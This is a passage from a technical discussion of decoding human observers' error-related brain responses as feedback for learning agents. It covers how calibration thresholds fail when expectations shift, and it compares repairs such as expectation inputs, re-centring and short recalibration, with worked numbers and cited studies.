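2. Calibrate the decoder on the reliable arm, then fix its threshold. Choosing a new threshold on the test data would hide the effect.
3. Test the decoder on new attempts by the reliable arm. This matched test gives the accuracy to expect when nothing has changed.
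4. Test it on the other two arms, mixed in random order with the reliable one.
5. Report the share of errors caught, the share of correct actions that raised a false alarm and the AUC, separately for each arm and observer.
6. Repeat the procedure with another group, calibrating on the unreliable arm.
7. Test the decoder on a different task, first with the calibration error rate and then with the reversed one. If it already fails at the same rate, the cause is more likely to be timing, pace or the kind of error.

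The next table shows the expected results if observers' forecasts match the arms' true rates. The noise is set so that each decoder catches 93 per cent of errors in the matched test. Each cell gives the share of errors caught, then the share of false alarms.

| Errors in the test | Outcome value | Signed prediction error | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93%, 7% | 93%, 7% | 93%, 7% |
| 50% | 93%, 7% | 62%, under 1% | 24%, 24% |
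| 90% | 93%, 7% | 18%, under 1% | 7%, 93% |

Balanced accuracy alone cannot distinguish a decoder with a poor signal from one with a badly placed threshold. The prediction-error decoder scores 59 per cent on the unreliable arm, but the separate figures show that it almost never raises a false alarm and misses errors because its threshold is too strict. Moving the threshold would restore its accuracy, which would not be possible if its signal were poor.

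The rarer kind of event determines how long the test has to be. If the decoder catches about half the errors, 100 errors give a standard error of 5 percentage points, while the six errors of one of Kim's participants give 20 points. On the unreliable arm, successes are the rare events, and collecting 100 of them takes 1,000 attempts. Twenty observers could split these into 50 attempts each, which is enough to estimate the group's average but not to tell whether a particular person's reactions follow outcome value or prediction error.

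### Repairs and what they assume

**Expectation as an input.** If reactions encode r − E, adding the observer's expected value E recovers the reward. Adding B's E of −0.4 to her signals of +2.4 and −0.6 gives +2 and −1 again. This correction assumes that the designer knows E and that the reaction encodes a prediction error. If the reaction encodes outcome value instead, adding E introduces an error. A's signals become 3.7 and 0.7, so the threshold is 2.2, and B's signal for success becomes 1.6, which is below it.

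It is safer to give the network E along with the reaction and let it learn how to weight E. This requires calibration data in which expectations vary, because the network can learn almost nothing about that weight from a session with a constant error rate. The designer also has to check that the network still uses the reaction. For the reliable arm, E alone predicts the outcome nine times in ten, so a network could score well while ignoring the face. Counting misses and false alarms within each level of expectation would show whether it does. If the reaction encodes surprise, adding E does not help when an observer thinks success and failure are equally likely, because both then draw the same reaction.

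The learning model that fills in forecasts between questions could also compute E from past outcomes, but in real use the designer may not know those outcomes, which is why a decoder is needed. Using the decoder's own earlier estimates instead can make a mistake permanent. Suppose the program wrongly assumes that B expects 1.7. When the arm drops the can, her signal is −0.6, and the program calculates a reward of 1.1, which is closer to a success than to a failure. It records a success, so it does not lower its estimate of what she expects. This method also requires that the observer watched throughout and updates her forecast at about the rate the model assumes.

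A designer can re-centre the signal by subtracting each new observer's average, which requires no labels. This works if A and B both watch an arm that succeeds half the time but keep their different beliefs about it. Their average prediction errors are then −1.2 and +0.9, the midpoints between their reactions to success and failure. But if each watches an arm that performs as she expects, both averages are zero, so re-centring changes nothing and the decoder still misses B's failures.

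Re-centring can even break a decoder that worked. If reactions encode outcome value, the average signal is 1.7 for A's arm and −0.4 for B's. Subtracting these averages turns each reward into a prediction error, and A's threshold again misses B's failures. Re-centring is therefore safe only if the calibration and test sessions have the same share of successes.

Adapting a decoder on its own guesses carries a similar risk. In a study of transfer to new people by Schonleitner and colleagues, cited by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, a decoder trained on others had a balanced accuracy of 72.7 per cent. Adapting it with the new person's labelled trials raised this to 84.3 per cent, close to the 88.3 per cent of a decoder trained on that person alone. Using its own guesses as labels instead lowered accuracy to 68.5 per cent. This method helped only where the decoder was already doing better than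 average, so it is unlikely to help a decoder that misses most of an observer's failures.

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues shifted responses from an earlier task to match the timing of a new one, which cut the calibration period by up to half (*Latency correction of error-related potentials reduces BCI calibration time*). Omedes, Iturrate and colleagues tried low-frequency features in place of features tied to particular moments (*Using frequency-domain features for the generalization of EEG error-related potentials*, 2013). Both methods address differences in timing, but the decoder still needs a new threshold if a change of expectation weakens or reverses the response.

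A short recalibration with labelled trials from the new observer and the new agent requires the fewest assumptions about what the reaction encodes. Iturrate and colleagues compared adapting the old decoder, by moving its average error and correct responses 5 per cent of the way towards each new example, with training a new decoder from scratch. The adapted decoder did better at first, but the new one overtook it after 66 trials in one direction of transfer and 32 in the other. After 300 trials the adapted decoder was still 3 to 4 points behind.

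The adapted decoder starts slowly because each new example has a weight of only 5 per cent, so an old average keeps half its influence until about 14 new examples have arrived. With 20 per cent errors, collecting 14 errors takes about 70 trials. A new decoder outperformed the adapted one after fewer than 100 trials, or about five minutes of recording. Kim and colleagues, who trained the simulated arm from replayed recordings, object that calibrating each user doesn't scale to practical settings, but five minutes is a small burden in many applications.

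Recalibration assumes that the observer's expectations stay as they were during those five minutes. They won't if the agent is learning, because each improvement raises what she expects and so changes the right threshold. A designer could recalibrate at intervals, using a few attempts whose outcome is known.

Xu and colleagues' training method avoids the moving threshold in another way. They showed people 10 or 20 complete games before the agent started to learn, decoded the reactions, and trained a model of the feedback to replace the observers. The observers never saw the agent improve, so their expectations could not follow its progress. The method relies on those early games containing the situations the agent will later meet. A skilled agent may reach states that no early game included, where the model has to extrapolate.
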